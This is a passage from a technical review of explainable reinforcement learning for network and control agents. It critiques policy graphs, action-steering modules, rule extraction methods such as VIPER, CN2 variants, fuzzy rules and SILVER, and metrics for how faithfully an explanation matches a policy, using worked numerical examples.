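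The two averages also describe different situations. Jabbari and colleagues report that several groups are present in only 17 percent of time steps, and that the agent diverts resources from Group 0 in 72 percent of those. They use this to explain why full allocation is so common. It also undermines the comparison of rewards, because when only one group is present, it gets all the resources whatever the agent does. Full allocation therefore covers the 83 percent of steps with one group and another 4.8 percent with several, so partial allocation was impossible in about 95 percent of the steps behind the 0.73 figure. The table gives two sets of made-up rewards that both produce the published averages.

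| Average reward | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Full allocation, one group present | 0.720 | 0.737 |
| Full allocation, several groups present | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Partial allocation, several groups present | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Full allocation, all steps | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In case A the agent loses 0.10 whenever it diverts resources, and in case B it gains 0.20. The two cases look the same in the policy graph because it leaves out the number of groups.

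Other evidence is divided on whether the scheduler should mix groups. An and colleagues compared their learned scheduler with one that serves the groups strictly in turn and never mixes them. On measured indoor channels with one slowly moving client, the learned scheduler reached an efficiency of 0.713 and the strict one 0.662. At higher speed, the figures were 0.670 and 0.584. Mixing groups is therefore not always a mistake, though the schedulers differ in other ways too. But when Duttagupta and colleagues replaced the scheduler's actions with ones that had earned higher rewards in similar states, the new actions served Group 0 more fully and left out Group 1 more often. Perhaps some mixing helps and this agent does too much of it.

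The question would be straightforward to settle because the channels are recorded. For each time step with several groups, researchers could compute the reward for both allocations and compare them. To test the diagnosis of the fairness term, they could retrain with J computed over a recent window instead of the whole run. Jabbari and colleagues report no such repair for the scheduler.

### Two learning algorithms on the same scheduler

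Duttagupta and colleagues used SymbXRL to compare two versions of the scheduler. One uses An and colleagues' algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a reward during training for varied choices. The other uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

The DQN agent's graph has one dominant node. In 58 percent of decisions, the agent schedules the largest number of Group 0 users seen so far, and it repeats this action 90 percent of the time. The SAC agent spreads its decisions across several nodes and often moves from few users to many and then partway back. Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that the DQN agent's deterministic policy is more efficient for Group 0.

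The graphs show that the two agents behave differently, which an operator choosing between them would want to know. But the difference in variety is partly built into the algorithms, the number of scheduled users is a poor measure of efficiency when users interfere, and the comparison includes no rewards. An and colleagues' own tests suggest that the dominant node may instead reflect a failure to learn, since an agent that has not learned the differences between states may also repeat one action most of the time. They could not get DQN to converge on any network larger than one with four antennas, four users and ten possible actions, whereas seven users allow more than a hundred actions. Comparing the two agents' rewards on the same recorded channels would show which explanation is right.

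SymbXRL also compared two slicing agents, one rewarded mainly for throughput in the video slice and the other for short queues in the low-latency slice. Both kept the low-latency queue steady in its lowest quartile, and the second agent did so only slightly more often. Duttagupta and colleagues infer that changing the reward weights is not enough to tune the agent. But if the software computed quartiles separately for each agent, one agent's lowest quartile could contain much longer queues than the other's, and the labels would hide a real improvement.

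### SIA's action refinement, line by line

The optional module that replaces actions lets a reactive agent benefit from forecasts without retraining. At each decision it proceeds as follows.

1. It labels the current measurements and the forecast.
2. It sets the output to the agent's own action, which stands unless a later step replaces it.
3. It takes the first variable that has a forecast and looks in that variable's graph for a past transition from the current label to the forecast label. If there is none, it moves to the next variable.
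4. Among the actions recorded for that transition, it finds the one with the highest average reward.
5. It looks up the average reward of the agent's action under the current label, or uses zero if there is no record.
6. If the first average exceeds the second by more than a threshold τ, it outputs the recorded action and stops. Otherwise it goes to the next variable. Jabbari and colleagues set τ to 3 percent.

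Steps 4 and 5 compare averages taken over different sets of cases. The average in step 4 covers only cases where the forecast change happened, while the one in step 5 covers everything that followed the current label. A streaming example shows the effect, although Jabbari and colleagues applied the module only to the scheduler and the slicing agent. In the example, throughput is High and stays High 80 percent of the time. If it falls to Low, a chunk at 2,850 kilobits per second stalls for 0.9 seconds. The average rewards below leave out the penalty for quality changes.

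| Action | Throughput stays High | Throughput falls to Low | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,850 | 2.85 | −1.02 | 2.08 |
| 1,200 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Suppose the agent proposes 2,850 and the forecast is Low. The best action for that transition is 1,200, with an average of 1.20. The module compares this with 2.08 and keeps the agent's action, although a comparison with −1.02, the agent's average for the same transition, would favour switching. The rule thus fails in the situation where forecasts are supposed to help. When the forecast is High, the best average is 2.85, which beats 2.08 even though it belongs to the agent's own action. The module then replaces the action with itself and stops without checking the remaining variables. Using the agent's average for the same transition in step 5 would fix both problems.

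Choosing the highest of several averages also favours those that are too high by chance. Suppose ten alternative actions all have a true average reward of 0.70, the same as the agent's action, and each recorded average has a standard error of 0.10. The highest of the ten will be about 0.85 on average, and it will exceed a threshold of 0.72 more than 99 percent of the time. The module would therefore override almost every decision with no real benefit. Trying an overrated action corrects its average over time, but the module may never try an underrated action again.

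Stopping at the first variable makes the result depend on the order of the list. If bitrate comes before buffer size, the module may give a slice more capacity to improve its bitrate even if relieving another queue has a larger expected gain. The paper doesn't give the order or a reason for preferring one.

Another problem is that some of the quantities SIA forecasts depend on the agent's own actions. For the scheduler, SIA forecasts each user's best achievable rate, which depends on the radio channel and not on the agent. For the slicing agent, it forecasts the transmission bitrate and the buffer size, which Jabbari and colleagues call exogenous. But Duttagupta and colleagues write that this agent's actions affect all of its next inputs. They are surely right, since a slice with more capacity sends more data and empties its queue sooner.

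A forecast of such a variable assumes that the agent will act as it usually does. Suppose a slice's buffer has gone from High to Low 100 times. In 90 of those cases the agent had added capacity, and the average reward was 0.8. In the other ten it had changed nothing and the traffic happened to stop. The average reward was then 0.9, because the other slices kept their capacity. The forecaster predicts a fall to Low because the agent normally adds capacity. But the module cancels the extra capacity because "no change" has the highest average reward for this transition. The buffer therefore stays High, and the forecast is wrong.

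The module maximizes the reward of a single step. *ColO-RAN* (2021), which introduced the slicing agent, explains that its training method includes a critic so that the agent chooses actions that work in the long run rather than ones that occasionally earn a high immediate reward. The module's averages bring back the bias toward immediate reward that the critic was meant to remove. This matters less for the antenna scheduler, because its decisions don't alter the channels and affect later rewards only through the fairness totals, which soon barely respond to its decisions.

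### Steering by intent

SymbXRL's version, called intent-based action steering, searches the log for earlier states similar to the current one instead of using forecasts. It compares the actions the agent took in those states with the agent's current proposal and picks the one with the highest reward. Operators can also add conditions in the same notation as the explanations, such as notSchedule(6), which bars the agent from scheduling user 6.

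Duttagupta and colleagues tested the reward search on the antenna scheduler over ten episodes, with fast-moving users and no direct line of sight to the antennas. Before steering, the agent mostly scheduled 25 or 75 percent of the users in Group 0; afterwards, it mostly scheduled 75 or 100 percent. It scheduled nobody from Group 1 in 13.2 percent more cases. The median gain in total reward was 11.76 percent.

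They tested a condition by barring user 6 from about time step 1,700 to 2,200. Steering searched for similar states in which the agent had left out user 6 and reused the best of those actions. For comparison, they deleted user 6 from the agent's decisions. Total reward kept rising relative to the unmodified agent with steering, but quickly fell behind with deletion.

This shows that an operator can impose the condition without losing reward, at least on this agent. It doesn't show that the condition itself has little effect on reward, because steering combined it with a search that raises the reward anyway, and there is no comparison of steering with and without the condition. The condition also looks harmless because the fairness term saturates, as Jabbari and colleagues found, so the reward barely reflects the harm done to user 6. If all seven users had received equal amounts of data for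 1,700 steps and user 6 then got nothing for 500, fairness would fall only from 1 to 0.993, which would lower the reward by 0.003.

Duttagupta and colleagues also stopped training early, after 68 or 115 episodes instead of 205, and switched on steering a quarter of the way through the test. Both agents finished ahead of the fully trained agent, which ran without steering. Stopping at 68 episodes saved two thirds of the training time, or almost 14 hours. However, all three agents had already reached the stable part of training, and the fully trained agent had no access to the log. Steering it with the log too would show how much the extra training helps.

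### Why the rival methods gained so little

Both papers compare their gains with those of earlier explanation methods.

| Agent and paper | Gain in reward | Rival method | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing, SIA | 25.7% | EXPLORA | 1.8% |
| Antenna scheduler, SIA | 12.0% | Metis | 0.1% |
| Antenna scheduler, SymbXRL | 11.76% (median) | Metis | 0.07% |

A perfect imitation of the agent would earn exactly the agent's reward, so a good Metis tree should produce a gain near zero. Meng and colleagues report differences of less than 0.6 percent between Pensieve and its tree, and they count that as a success. To get a better controller, they repeated examples of the neglected bitrates in the training data until each made up about 1 percent. The resulting tree beat Pensieve by about 1 percent on average.

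EXPLORA tries to improve the agent through a deliberately narrow search. If the proposed action's expected reward is below the recent average, EXPLORA considers only actions that have directly followed the previous action in its graph. Fiandrino and colleagues describe this restriction as a worst case. They report bitrate gains of 4 percent at the median and 10 percent in the tail of the distribution, which are hard to compare with a gain in reward.

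The slicing reward adds weighted bitrate and packet counts and subtracts a weighted queue length, so percentage changes in it can be misleading. Suppose the three terms are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.2. Shortening the queue by a tenth raises the reward to 0.25, a gain of 25 percent, although users would notice only a slightly shorter delay. Reporting the change in each term would make the 25.7 percent figure much more informative.

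On the antenna scheduler, SIA's module gained 12.0 percent using forecasts, and SymbXRL's gained a median of 11.76 percent without them. The test conditions may differ, but the similarity suggests that most of the benefit comes from reusing actions with high past rewards. Running SIA's module with shuffled forecasts would measure how much the forecasts add.

### Does a higher reward validate the explanation?

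The gains are evidence that the stored experience is useful and that situations with the same label share something that affects the reward. Otherwise, looking up past rewards would guide new decisions no better than chance. A designer could use the gains to choose between labeling schemes.

The gain in reward is not evidence about why the network acted. A controller that ignores its inputs and picks with equal probability between two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0 in any given state, earns 0.5 on average. A log of its behaviour soon contains enough data to identify the better action under each label, and the module can then double the reward, even though the controller had no reasons for the graph to describe. A controller that already takes the best action every time cannot be improved, so the gain would be zero even if the graph described its behaviour perfectly. The size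 of the gain therefore depends heavily on how bad the original controller was.

The module also uses different information from an explanation of the policy. It needs the average reward of each action, including actions the agent rarely takes, whereas an explanation needs the agent's choice in each state and can omit rewards. If someone scrambled the action probabilities in SIA's graphs but kept the average rewards, the module would make the same replacements, even though every explanation based on those probabilities would be wrong.

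A redesign can provide stronger evidence because it can test a specific claim. If misaligned inputs mislead the agent, then aligning them and changing nothing else should help, and a comparable change elsewhere should not. Even then, the result would show only how the inputs affect training, and finding the cause of any single decision would require a separate test.

### One graph, two controllers

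Once the module starts replacing actions, SIA's graph can misrepresent the network's choices. Suppose the network always picks 750 kilobits per second under some label, and the module replaces this with 1,200 in 40 percent of cases. If the software stores the actions that the player carries out, the graph shows a 60 percent probability of 750 and a 40 percent probability of 1,200. An operator would wrongly conclude that the network's choice varies under that label. The influence scores and mutual information would also be wrong, since SIA calculates both from the same counts.

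The module also changes the network's inputs. Pensieve takes the previous bitrate as an input, so replacing its choice for one chunk affects its input for the next and may lead it to states it would rarely reach by itself. The network still makes its own choices in those states, but they may be weak evidence of how it behaves without the module.

Keeping separate records of proposed and executed actions would solve most of this. In Fiandrino and colleagues' design, the agent's message passes through EXPLORA before it reaches the base station, so the software can record both. Action probabilities should come from the proposed actions and average rewards from the executed ones. But when the module replaces a proposed action, it gets no new reward data for that action. The network's preferred action can therefore keep a low average from a few unlucky trials, and the module will keep replacing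 it.

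## Extracting if-then rules from a policy

Unlike SIA's per-variable graphs, an if-then rule can combine several variables and names a single action. For example, two rules plus a default completely describe the earlier slicing controller: shift if A is high and B is low, shift if A is low and B is high, and otherwise hold. The separate graphs would look the same if the controller decided by coin toss. But naming a single action loses information. If a policy picks 750 kilobits per second in 60 percent of visits to some state and 1,200 in the rest, a rule keeps only the 750 and drops the shares that a graph would record.

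### A small rule set for the streaming agent

Suppose someone has extracted three rules from a streaming agent.

1. If the buffer holds less than 8 seconds, choose 300 kilobits per second.
2. If throughput is above 3 megabits per second and the buffer holds at least 5 seconds, choose 2,850.
3. If throughput is below 1 megabit per second, choose 300.

| Buffer (seconds) | Throughput (megabits per second) | Matching rules | Bitrate |
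|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 2,850 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 and 3 | 300 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 and 2 | 300 or 2,850 |
| 15 | 2 | none | none |

In the second row the rules overlap harmlessly, because both give 300. In the third they conflict, and the fourth state is uncovered.

Extraction methods differ in how they handle such cases. An ordered list uses the first rule that matches, so here it outputs 300. But readers can't interpret rule 2 by itself, because it applies only when the buffer holds at least 8 seconds. Fuzzy systems average the outputs of the matching rules. With equal weights, they would output 1,575, which isn't one of Pensieve's six bitrates. A decision tree has no conflicts or gaps, because every state ends in exactly one leaf. A default rule at the end of a list also closes the gaps. However, both give an action even for states that never occurred in the log, where there is no evidence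 of what the policy would do.

### Boolean minimisation

To answer a question such as "when do you lower the bitrate?", Hayes and Shah's system collects the logged states in which the controller lowered the bitrate and describes each with yes-or-no predicates. It then uses Boolean minimisation to look for a short logical expression that is true in those states and false in the others.

The basic step merges two descriptions that differ in one predicate. If the agent lowers the bitrate when throughput and buffer are both low, and also when throughput is low but the buffer is not, the buffer makes no difference and the two descriptions merge into "throughput is low". This step repeats until no pair can be merged.

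Suppose the agent has lowered the bitrate at least once under each of the four combinations of throughput and buffer. The four descriptions then merge into an expression that is always true, so the operator learns nothing about when the agent lowers the bitrate. This happens even if the agent lowers it in 95 percent of cases when both are low and in 1 percent otherwise, because minimisation uses only whether a combination occurred, not how often. Policies that sample actions from a probability distribution will often cause this problem, as will coarse predicates, which group together readings that lead to different actions.

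One remedy is to include a combination in an action's description only if that action is the most common one for the combination. But an action that is never the most common would then have no description. Terra and colleagues instead use a summariser based on clustering.

### Trees that avoid costly mistakes

A decision tree checks one condition at each branching point, so each path from the root to a leaf is a rule that joins several conditions. The simplest way to extract a tree is to log the network's states and actions and choose splits that separate the actions. But the log contains only states that the network reaches, so once the tree makes a mistake, it may enter states for which it has no training data.

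VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, deals with this by running the tree itself and recording the states it reaches. It looks up the network's action in each state, adds these state-action pairs to the training data and fits a new tree. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

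Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the expected return from following the network from s onward. Suppose the buffer is full, the expected return is 40, and the worst bitrate would give 39.5, so the weight is 0.5. With a nearly empty buffer, the corresponding returns might be 30 and 10, for a weight of 20. The second state then appears 40 times as often in the training sample, and the tree uses more of its limited number of splits on states like it.

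A state's weight depends on its worst action, which may not be the one the tree is likely to choose by mistake. If actions 300 and 750 are equally good in some state and 4,300 would be disastrous, the state gets a large weight, even though confusing 300 with 750 would do no harm.

Metis, from Meng and colleagues, applies this approach to network controllers. It resamples the logged decisions by how much a wrong choice could hurt performance, fits a tree, and prunes branches until the tree is small enough for an operator to read. Because of this resampling, a Metis tree can differ from Pensieve in many unimportant states and still perform almost as well.

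### Accepting any near-equal action

When two actions are equally good, a network's choice between them can be arbitrary, and rules that reproduce every such choice become long. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) therefore attaches a set of acceptable actions to each state. An action is acceptable if its probability is at least 90 percent of the most probable action's. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, the threshold is 0.405, so the first two actions qualify.

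Their algorithm extends CN2, an older rule learner that adds one rule at a time to an ordered list. It scores a candidate rule by

$$\frac{\hat{E}}{E}\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

where E is the number of states in the data, P is the number in which the rule's action is acceptable, and the hats mark the same counts among states the rule covers. Suppose "right" is acceptable in 600 of 1,000 states. A rule that covers 400 states and is acceptable in 380 of them scores 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.14. A flawless rule that covers only 50 states scores 0.02, so the algorithm prefers the broad rule with a few errors.

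Coppens and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that walks to the top right corner of a 20-by-20 grid and loses extra reward for stepping in mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. Standard CN2 needs one label per cell, so it is given one of the two at random and produces a patchwork of regions. The set-valued version finds two rules: go right until the edge, then go up. These rules describe a policy nearly as good as the agent's, but they may not predict the agent's next step. An agent that alternates between up and right would disagree with them in about half the cells.

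The method also relies on probabilities that reflect how good each action is, so Coppens and colleagues chose a learning algorithm that produces them. Other algorithms can give 95 percent probability to one of two equally good actions, and the 90 percent threshold would then exclude the other.

Coppens and colleagues extracted ten ordered rules from 50 episodes of a Mario game. Seven of the ten prescribe jumping. The ninth has no effect, because the default that follows it also prescribes jumping. The researchers acknowledge that the rules make Mario jump too much to earn a high reward, since he also has to move right to finish the level. They therefore ran the network again, compared its actions with those the rules prescribed, and added each disagreement to the training data of the rule responsible. The algorithm then split that rule into more specific ones. The refined rules earned about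 as much reward as the network over 50 episodes, but one of them has seven conditions. The original ten rules are easy to read but perform poorly, so they explain only the agent's general tendencies.

### Fuzzy rules for continuous actions

Sharp thresholds are awkward if the action is a continuous quantity such as engine thrust, because the output jumps at each one. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, use rules that apply to a degree. Their policy lands a simulated spacecraft using eight inputs, including position, velocity and tilt. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side thrusters. They build the rules from 5,000 logged decisions as follows.

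1. A clustering algorithm, K-means, divides the states into groups. Each group becomes a rule, with a centre and a spread for every input.
2. A membership function measures how well an input fits the rule. The triangular version is 1 at the centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 spreads on either side.
3. The eight memberships are multiplied to give the rule's firing strength, so a single input outside its triangle switches the rule off.
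4. A regression fits the action as a linear function of the inputs, with more weight on states where the rule fires strongly.
5. In a new state, the output is the average of all the linear functions, weighted by firing strength.

A fuzzy rule for streaming might be centred on a throughput of 10 megabits per second, with a spread of 2, and a buffer of 12 seconds. At a throughput of 11.5 and a buffer of 12, the memberships are 0.5 and 1, so the rule fires at 0.5. If its linear function gives 1,200, and another rule fires at 0.1 and gives 1,850, the output is the weighted average (0.5 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 1,850)/0.6, or about 1,308 kilobits per second.

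Araballi and colleagues emphasize that 16 fuzzy rules matched the policy's actions in 81.5 percent of cases, compared with 60.1 percent for a decision tree with 16 leaves. The last column of the table shows how many numbers each model has to store.

| Model | Match with policy | Mean squared error | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 16 leaves | 60.1% | 0.0074 | 62 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, triangular | 81.5% | 0.0053 | 544 |
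| 16 fuzzy rules, Gaussian | 81.4% | 0.0037 | 544 |
| 8 fuzzy rules, triangular | 95.8% | 0.0012 | 272 |
| 4 fuzzy rules, triangular | 97.8% | 0.0007 | 136 |
| Small neural network | 96.8% | 0.0016 | 354 |

Each fuzzy rule needs eight centres, eight spreads and two linear functions with nine coefficients each, which makes 34 numbers. Each tree leaf needs two numbers, one for each output, and each of the 15 splits needs an input and a threshold. The 16 rules are therefore almost nine times as large as the tree, and larger than the small neural network used as the opaque alternative. A tree as large as the rule set would have about 136 leaves.

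Araballi and colleagues also do not define a match. Two continuous thrusts are almost never identical, so the percentages must depend on a tolerance or a division into categories, and the choice matters a great deal. The typical error (root mean square) is 0.073 for the 16 triangular rules and 0.086 for the tree, on a scale from −1 to 1. If these errors were normally distributed, a tolerance of 0.2 would give both models a match of at least 98 percent on each output. The Gaussian rules have a 30 percent lower squared error than the triangular ones but the same match. Checking whether the same engines fire would be more meaningful, since the simulator turns the main engine off below 0 and the side thrusters off between −0.5 and 0.5.

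The result for four rules is more impressive than the one for 16. Araballi and colleagues suggest that 16 rules split coherent situations into fragments. Perhaps the policy is also close to linear in the states it visits. The paper should have tested this by including a baseline with a single linear function for each output, 18 numbers in all.

The printed rules are simpler than the model. One leaves out the linear functions and sets the main engine to −0.37 and the side thrusters to 0.02 if the craft tilts to the positive side. Another sets the side thrusters to −1.74, which is outside the permitted range. These figures may be the constant terms of the linear functions, which give the output when every input is zero rather than in the region the rule covers. Araballi and colleagues also describe side thrusts of both 0.71 and −1.74 as corrections to the right, although they have opposite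 signs.

Their other quality measures need similar care. They measure focus by squaring each rule's share of the total firing strength and adding the squares, so a single active rule scores 1. The triangular rules average 0.81 and the Gaussian ones 0.72, which suggests that fewer triangular rules are active at once. But in their worked example, two rules with strengths of 0.7 and 0.28 should score 0.59, not the 0.89 they report. Their measure of coverage, 0.93 for the triangular rules, takes the best membership for each input separately. One rule can fit the altitude and another the speed while neither fires, so a high score does not guarantee that any rule applies.

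### From Shapley values to rules

Shapley values explain one decision at a time. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) tried to turn them into a rule for the whole policy. Their method, later known as SILVER, computes a vector of Shapley values for each logged state, with one value per input. It groups the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions and looks for vectors about equally far from two cluster centres. The states behind these vectors should lie near the policy's decision boundary, so the method fits a linear function to them.

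For a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, the resulting rule is to push left if

$$-0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018 > 0$$

and otherwise right, where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their rates of change. A pole that leans or falls to the right thus leads to a push to the right. Li and colleagues extracted rules from three such networks, and all three rules earned the maximum reward of 500 in the test episodes. That is weak evidence that they match the networks, because many different linear rules can balance the pole.

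In a second task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Li and colleagues report that two of the extracted rules outperformed their networks. One rule accelerates left if 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3 is positive and right otherwise. The other uses 0.003x − ẋ − 0.12. But in the standard simulator, position x stays between −1.2 and 0.6 and velocity ẋ between −0.07 and 0.07, so both expressions are always negative. Both rules would therefore always accelerate right, which cannot get the car out of the valley. Unless the inputs were rescaled, the printed rules are not the ones Li and colleagues tested.

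With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so distance no longer shows which action it belongs to. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, therefore label each boundary state with the network's action and fit trees and regressions to these states for two Atari games. One boundary point per pair of actions gives only 36 training examples for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man, very few for models with 16 inputs. Agreement with the network was also a poor guide to performance. One surrogate matched 82.9 percent of the network's actions in Ms. Pac-Man but earned little reward, while another matched only 54.7 percent in Road Runner and did better than the network.

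The successor, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), drops the boundary points and trains the surrogate on every state the network visits. It still computes Shapley values but does not use them to fit the surrogate. The surrogate is therefore an ordinary imitation of the network, and the Shapley values are a separate explanation.

Qian and colleagues found that trees earned almost the same reward as two of the three networks in each Atari game. The third network always took the same action, so every surrogate matched it trivially. Linear regression did badly because it treats action numbers as quantities. In their lunar lander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so averaging left and right gives 2, which fires the main engine.

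On one lander network, a tree matched 78 percent of the network's actions and obtained 45.6 percent of its return. Logistic regression matched 73 percent of the actions but obtained 198.4 percent of the return. Because it nearly doubled the return, logistic regression must act differently from the network in some important states, which makes it a better controller but a questionable explanation of the network's policy.

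The Atari trees are also harder to read than they look. Their inputs are 16 unnamed outputs of an image-processing network, so a typical condition is "feature 13 is at most 0.81". Qian and colleagues display trees cut to three levels but report results for the full trees, so readers don't see the model that produced the results.

### Using rules to find weaknesses

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) use rules to look for situations where a policy acts badly. Their method, LEGIBLE, first mines rules from 600 episodes. Positive rules name an action the policy takes, and negative rules name the action it avoids, defined as the one with the lowest estimated value. The rule learner favours inputs that LIME rates as important. It discards rules that are less than 90 percent accurate or apply in less than 1 percent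 of cases.

Next, LEGIBLE generalises each rule using symmetries that a person has specified. In Pac-Man, rotating the maze 90 degrees should rotate the best move with it. The rule "avoid north if there is a wall to the north" therefore produces three more, for east, south and west. For the antenna scheduler, a similar symmetry would be swapping two users along with all their measurements.

Finally, LEGIBLE runs the policy and enforces each family of rules in turn. If the matching positive rules agree on one action, it takes that action. If they conflict or none applies, it blocks the actions that negative rules forbid and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value. If the reward rises significantly, LEGIBLE has found a weakness in the policy, because the policy must have broken one of the rules and obeying it helped.

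Tappler and colleagues tested policies in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Depending on the environment, between 5 and 16 percent of the rule families revealed a weakness. The lower figure is barely above chance, since a test at the 5 percent level flags some harmless rules. Randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses than symmetric ones in three of the driving tasks, so the chosen symmetries do not always help. In Pac-Man, the symmetric rules did consistently better. In two levels, the policies had not learned for every direction that they should not walk into a wall when there is no food that way.

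Enforcing several successful families together raised the average reward from 1,591 to 2,014 in one full-sized Pac-Man level and from 48 to 194 in a driving task. Doubling the training time instead gave 1,552 and 74. These large gains do not always show that the policy failed to generalise, because each family includes the original rule, which the policy may break in up to 10 percent of cases. Some of the gain could come from enforcing that rule more strictly. Enforcing the original rule alone would separate the two explanations.

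## Measuring whether an explanation matches the policy's behaviour

The studies of extracted rules scored their surrogates by agreement with the network's actions and by reward, and a surrogate could do well on one and badly on the other. Other measures count the contradictions among rules, or the states that no rule covers. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the metrics from 362 publications on explainable AI into 41 groups and treats fidelity, coverage and consistency as separate criteria. It also criticises the many studies that judge explanations by a few examples, because it is easy to pick favourable ones.

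### Agreement, recall and F1

Action agreement is the share of decisions in which the explanation predicts the policy's action:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{a}(s_i) = a_i]$$

Here N is the number of logged decisions, $a_i$ is the policy's action in state $s_i$, $\hat{a}(s_i)$ is the predicted action, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A poor explanation can score high agreement when the policy takes one action most of the time. Suppose a streaming agent keeps its bitrate in 90 of 100 decisions and changes it in the other 10. The explanation "always keep the bitrate" then agrees with the agent 90 percent of the time, but it never predicts the changes, which operators most want explained.

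Per-action recall exposes this. For each action a, it is the share of the policy's uses of a that the explanation predicts correctly. F1 also penalizes false alarms:

$$F1_a = \frac{2\,C_a}{N_a + M_a}$$

where $N_a$ is how often the policy took action a, $M_a$ is how often the explanation predicted it, and $C_a$ is how often both happened together. Averaging over actions gives rare actions the same weight as common ones. The table compares "always keep" with a rule set that correctly predicts 80 of the 90 decisions to keep, five of the six to lower and three of the four to raise. Its ten false alarms are split evenly between lowering and raising.

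| Explanation | Agreement | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the bitrate | 90% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Rule set | 88% | 82% | 0.69 |

A rule set can agree with the policy slightly less often than a baseline that always predicts the most common action, yet be far more informative. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the share of the most common action is reported with it. Qian and colleagues found that this share was 100 percent for one network in each Atari game, meaning that the network always chose the same action.

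Agreement rates also need adjusting when a policy samples its actions. If a policy picks 750 kilobits per second with probability 0.6 and 1,200 with probability 0.4, the best possible rule can agree with it at most 60 percent of the time. A second copy of the same policy, sampling independently, would agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. It is better to compare the explanation's probabilities with the network's, or its predicted action with the network's most probable one.

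Agreement also treats all errors alike. If the policy picks 2,850, predicting 1,850 counts as the same error as predicting 300. The average distance between predicted and actual action is more useful when actions have an order, and necessary when they are continuous. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules for continuous actions, aiming for outputs close to the policy's, and separately assesses how well the rules solve the task.

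### Coverage, conflicts, return and trajectories

Coverage is the share of encountered states that at least one rule or graph node describes. Agreement has to be reported with coverage, because leaving difficult states out of an explanation can raise its agreement score. If rules cover 60 percent of states and match the policy's action in 95 percent of those, they match it in 57 percent of all states.

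Terra and colleagues measure conflicts by counting the conditions that appear under more than one action. For example, "throughput is low" counts as one conflict if it appears as a reason both to lower the bitrate and to keep it. The count doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs, so a conflict affecting half of all decisions counts the same as one affecting only a few.

Return measures how well the explanation performs when it is used to select actions in place of the policy. The usual figure is the explanation's average return divided by the policy's, which makes sense only if both returns are positive.

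Trajectory distance compares the states that the two controllers reach. Both start in the same state and face the same conditions, such as one recorded bandwidth trace, and

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t\rVert$$

is the average distance between the policy's state $s_t$ and the explanation's state $\hat{s}_t$ over T steps, with each variable scaled to a comparable range. This can give a different verdict from agreement. Rules that make every bitrate change one chunk late, in a video of 150 chunks with ten changes, disagree with the policy ten times but leave the buffer almost the same. A single missed reduction before an outage is one disagreement, yet it can empty the buffer and separate the two trajectories for a long time.

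In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) treat two controllers as equivalent if their trajectories from the same starting state are consistent over a finite number of runs. They acknowledge that this is a working assumption, since controllers with identical outputs may have different internal logic.

A policy graph represents a trajectory as a sequence of nodes, and it can predict that sequence badly even if it predicts every action correctly. Topin and Veloso estimate the probability of moving from one node to another by averaging over the states inside the first node. Suppose half of a node's states have a filling buffer and always lead to node X, while the other half have a draining buffer and always lead to node Y. The graph gives X and Y a probability of 50 percent each, whether the buffer is filling or draining.

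### How small errors accumulate

If rules match a video-streaming policy in 95 percent of decisions, the expected number of mismatches in 200 steps (about 13 minutes of video) is 10. If the mismatches are independent, the chance of having none in those 200 steps is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

The figure of ten assumes that agreement remains at 95 percent after a mistake. But a mistake can lead to a state that the policy never visits, where nobody has checked the rules. In the worst case the rules never recover, and every step from the first mistake onward is wrong. With an error rate of ε per step, the expected number of wrong steps is then

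$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right]}{\varepsilon}$$

which is 181 of the 200 steps for ε = 0.05. Even at 99.9 percent agreement, the expected number rises from 0.2 with immediate recovery to 19 without any.

Real tasks fall between these cases. A streaming player with a full buffer absorbs one badly chosen bitrate and soon returns to familiar states. A pole balanced on a cart is harder to recover, because a wrong push tilts it further and leaves less time to correct. The same level of agreement between explanation and policy can therefore be adequate for one task and useless for another.

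### Turning textual explanations into testable rules

Terra and colleagues have applied these measures most thoroughly to symbolic explanations. They used trained agents for three standard tasks (balancing a pole, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and landing a spacecraft) and a fourth agent that controls the antenna tilt of seven simulated base stations serving 10,000 users. At each step, the fourth agent tilts an antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it alone. For each task, they logged about 10,000 decisions and produced explanations as follows.

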